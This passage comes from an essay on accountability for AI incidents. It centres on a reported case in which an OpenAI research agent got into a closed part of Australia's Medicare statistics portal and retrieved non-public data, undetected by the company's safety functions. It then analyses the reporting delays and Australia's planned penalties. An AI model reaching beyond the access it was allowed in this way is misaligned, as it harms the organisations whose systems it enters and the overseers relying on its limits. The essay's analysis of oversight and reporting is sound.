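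For that reason, a named owner seems more likely to have helped here, although this too is an inference. Checking the settings before a test, and sending a harmless request to an outside address to see whether it gets through, takes less insight than predicting what a new model will discover. The word "misconfigured" doesn't explain why the mistake happened. The staff may have had no checklist, or a checklist for an older kind of test. An investigator would want to know that before deciding whether anyone had been careless.

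Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

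### The Medicare portal

Australia had a reason to ask. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending got into a Medicare statistics website and retrieved data that wasn't public. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Documents that the government gave to parliament in November made it possible to reconstruct most of the delay. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

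| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had a record of it | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 |
| From that record until OpenAI told Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| From OpenAI's email until the Prime Minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

At OpenAI, one safety function failed to keep the agent out of a part of the site that was closed to the public, and another failed to detect the entry. The company found the breach only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. It is hard to say whether a named owner would have found it sooner. She could have pointed out that nobody was monitoring such runs, but the company would still have had to pay for the monitoring.

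The second delay is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information". A similar problem arises when an engineer keeps investigating a doubtful test result while the agents keep running. Someone responsible for notifying victims within, say, three days could plausibly have saved most of the 29 days. This is the most certain of these inferences, because the task required no technical discovery, only deciding to send a message and choosing a sensible recipient.

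OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am on a Thursday to a Services Australia address for tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They spent the following Monday and Tuesday confirming that the weakness was real. Services Australia took four days to report the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

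So the government was responsible for part of the delay. Services Australia also had a safety function, which was to detect intruders. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Two years earlier, national auditors had found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" (GovTech Review, *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*, 2024). An owner for the inbox could have saved about a day. An owner for detecting intrusions at the portal would have been more valuable, though that person might also have missed an attack that left few traces.

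OpenAI has promised to notify affected organisations immediately and update them regularly. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), it is also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents by the time of the hearing. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company apologised in September and announced an Australian task force.

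### What Australia plans to punish

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It plans a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company would commit this offence if its model did something harmful that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent.

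None of this is binding yet. The recommendation on reporting is only that officials consider a deadline, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that there is no new duty or starting date. OpenAI told the hearing it would welcome mandatory reporting. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police had not opened an investigation into the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

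The offence would put the blame on the company, which avoids one kind of moral crumple zone. "Reasonable steps" is also the standard that the British regulator applied to TSB's former chief information officer, and it allows for bad luck. However, a company facing prosecution might produce a list of named owners as evidence that it had taken reasonable steps. A court should then ask what those owners had the power to do, because otherwise the law would reward companies for appointing people without giving them any power.

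Companies that report quickly can expect some protection from penalties, according to the same HeadTopics article. This applies the just culture argument to companies instead of people. It seems sensible, since Services Australia learned of the breach when it did only because OpenAI emailed it. But protecting a company doesn't protect the engineer who first tells her manager. If she expects to be dismissed, she may not speak up in time for the company to meet the deadline. Lawmakers could make the protection depend on the company not punishing staff for honest reports, as Denmark did for its controllers.

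The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* now advises large organisations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risks from attackers' AI and from the organisation's own use of AI. An agency like Services Australia would then have someone to call when a worrying email arrives, though the executive would still need an engineer who knew the portal.

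The review was less independent than an air accident investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister's department ran it with several agencies, including the Signals Directorate and Services Australia. These agencies know the most about what happened in September, so investigators had to talk to them, but Services Australia's own conduct also needed examining. The government has published the recommendations without the findings, and the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested that national security was the reason. Withholding details of the portal's defences may be justified, but without the findings, outsiders can't check whether the review examined the unread email as closely as it examined OpenAI.
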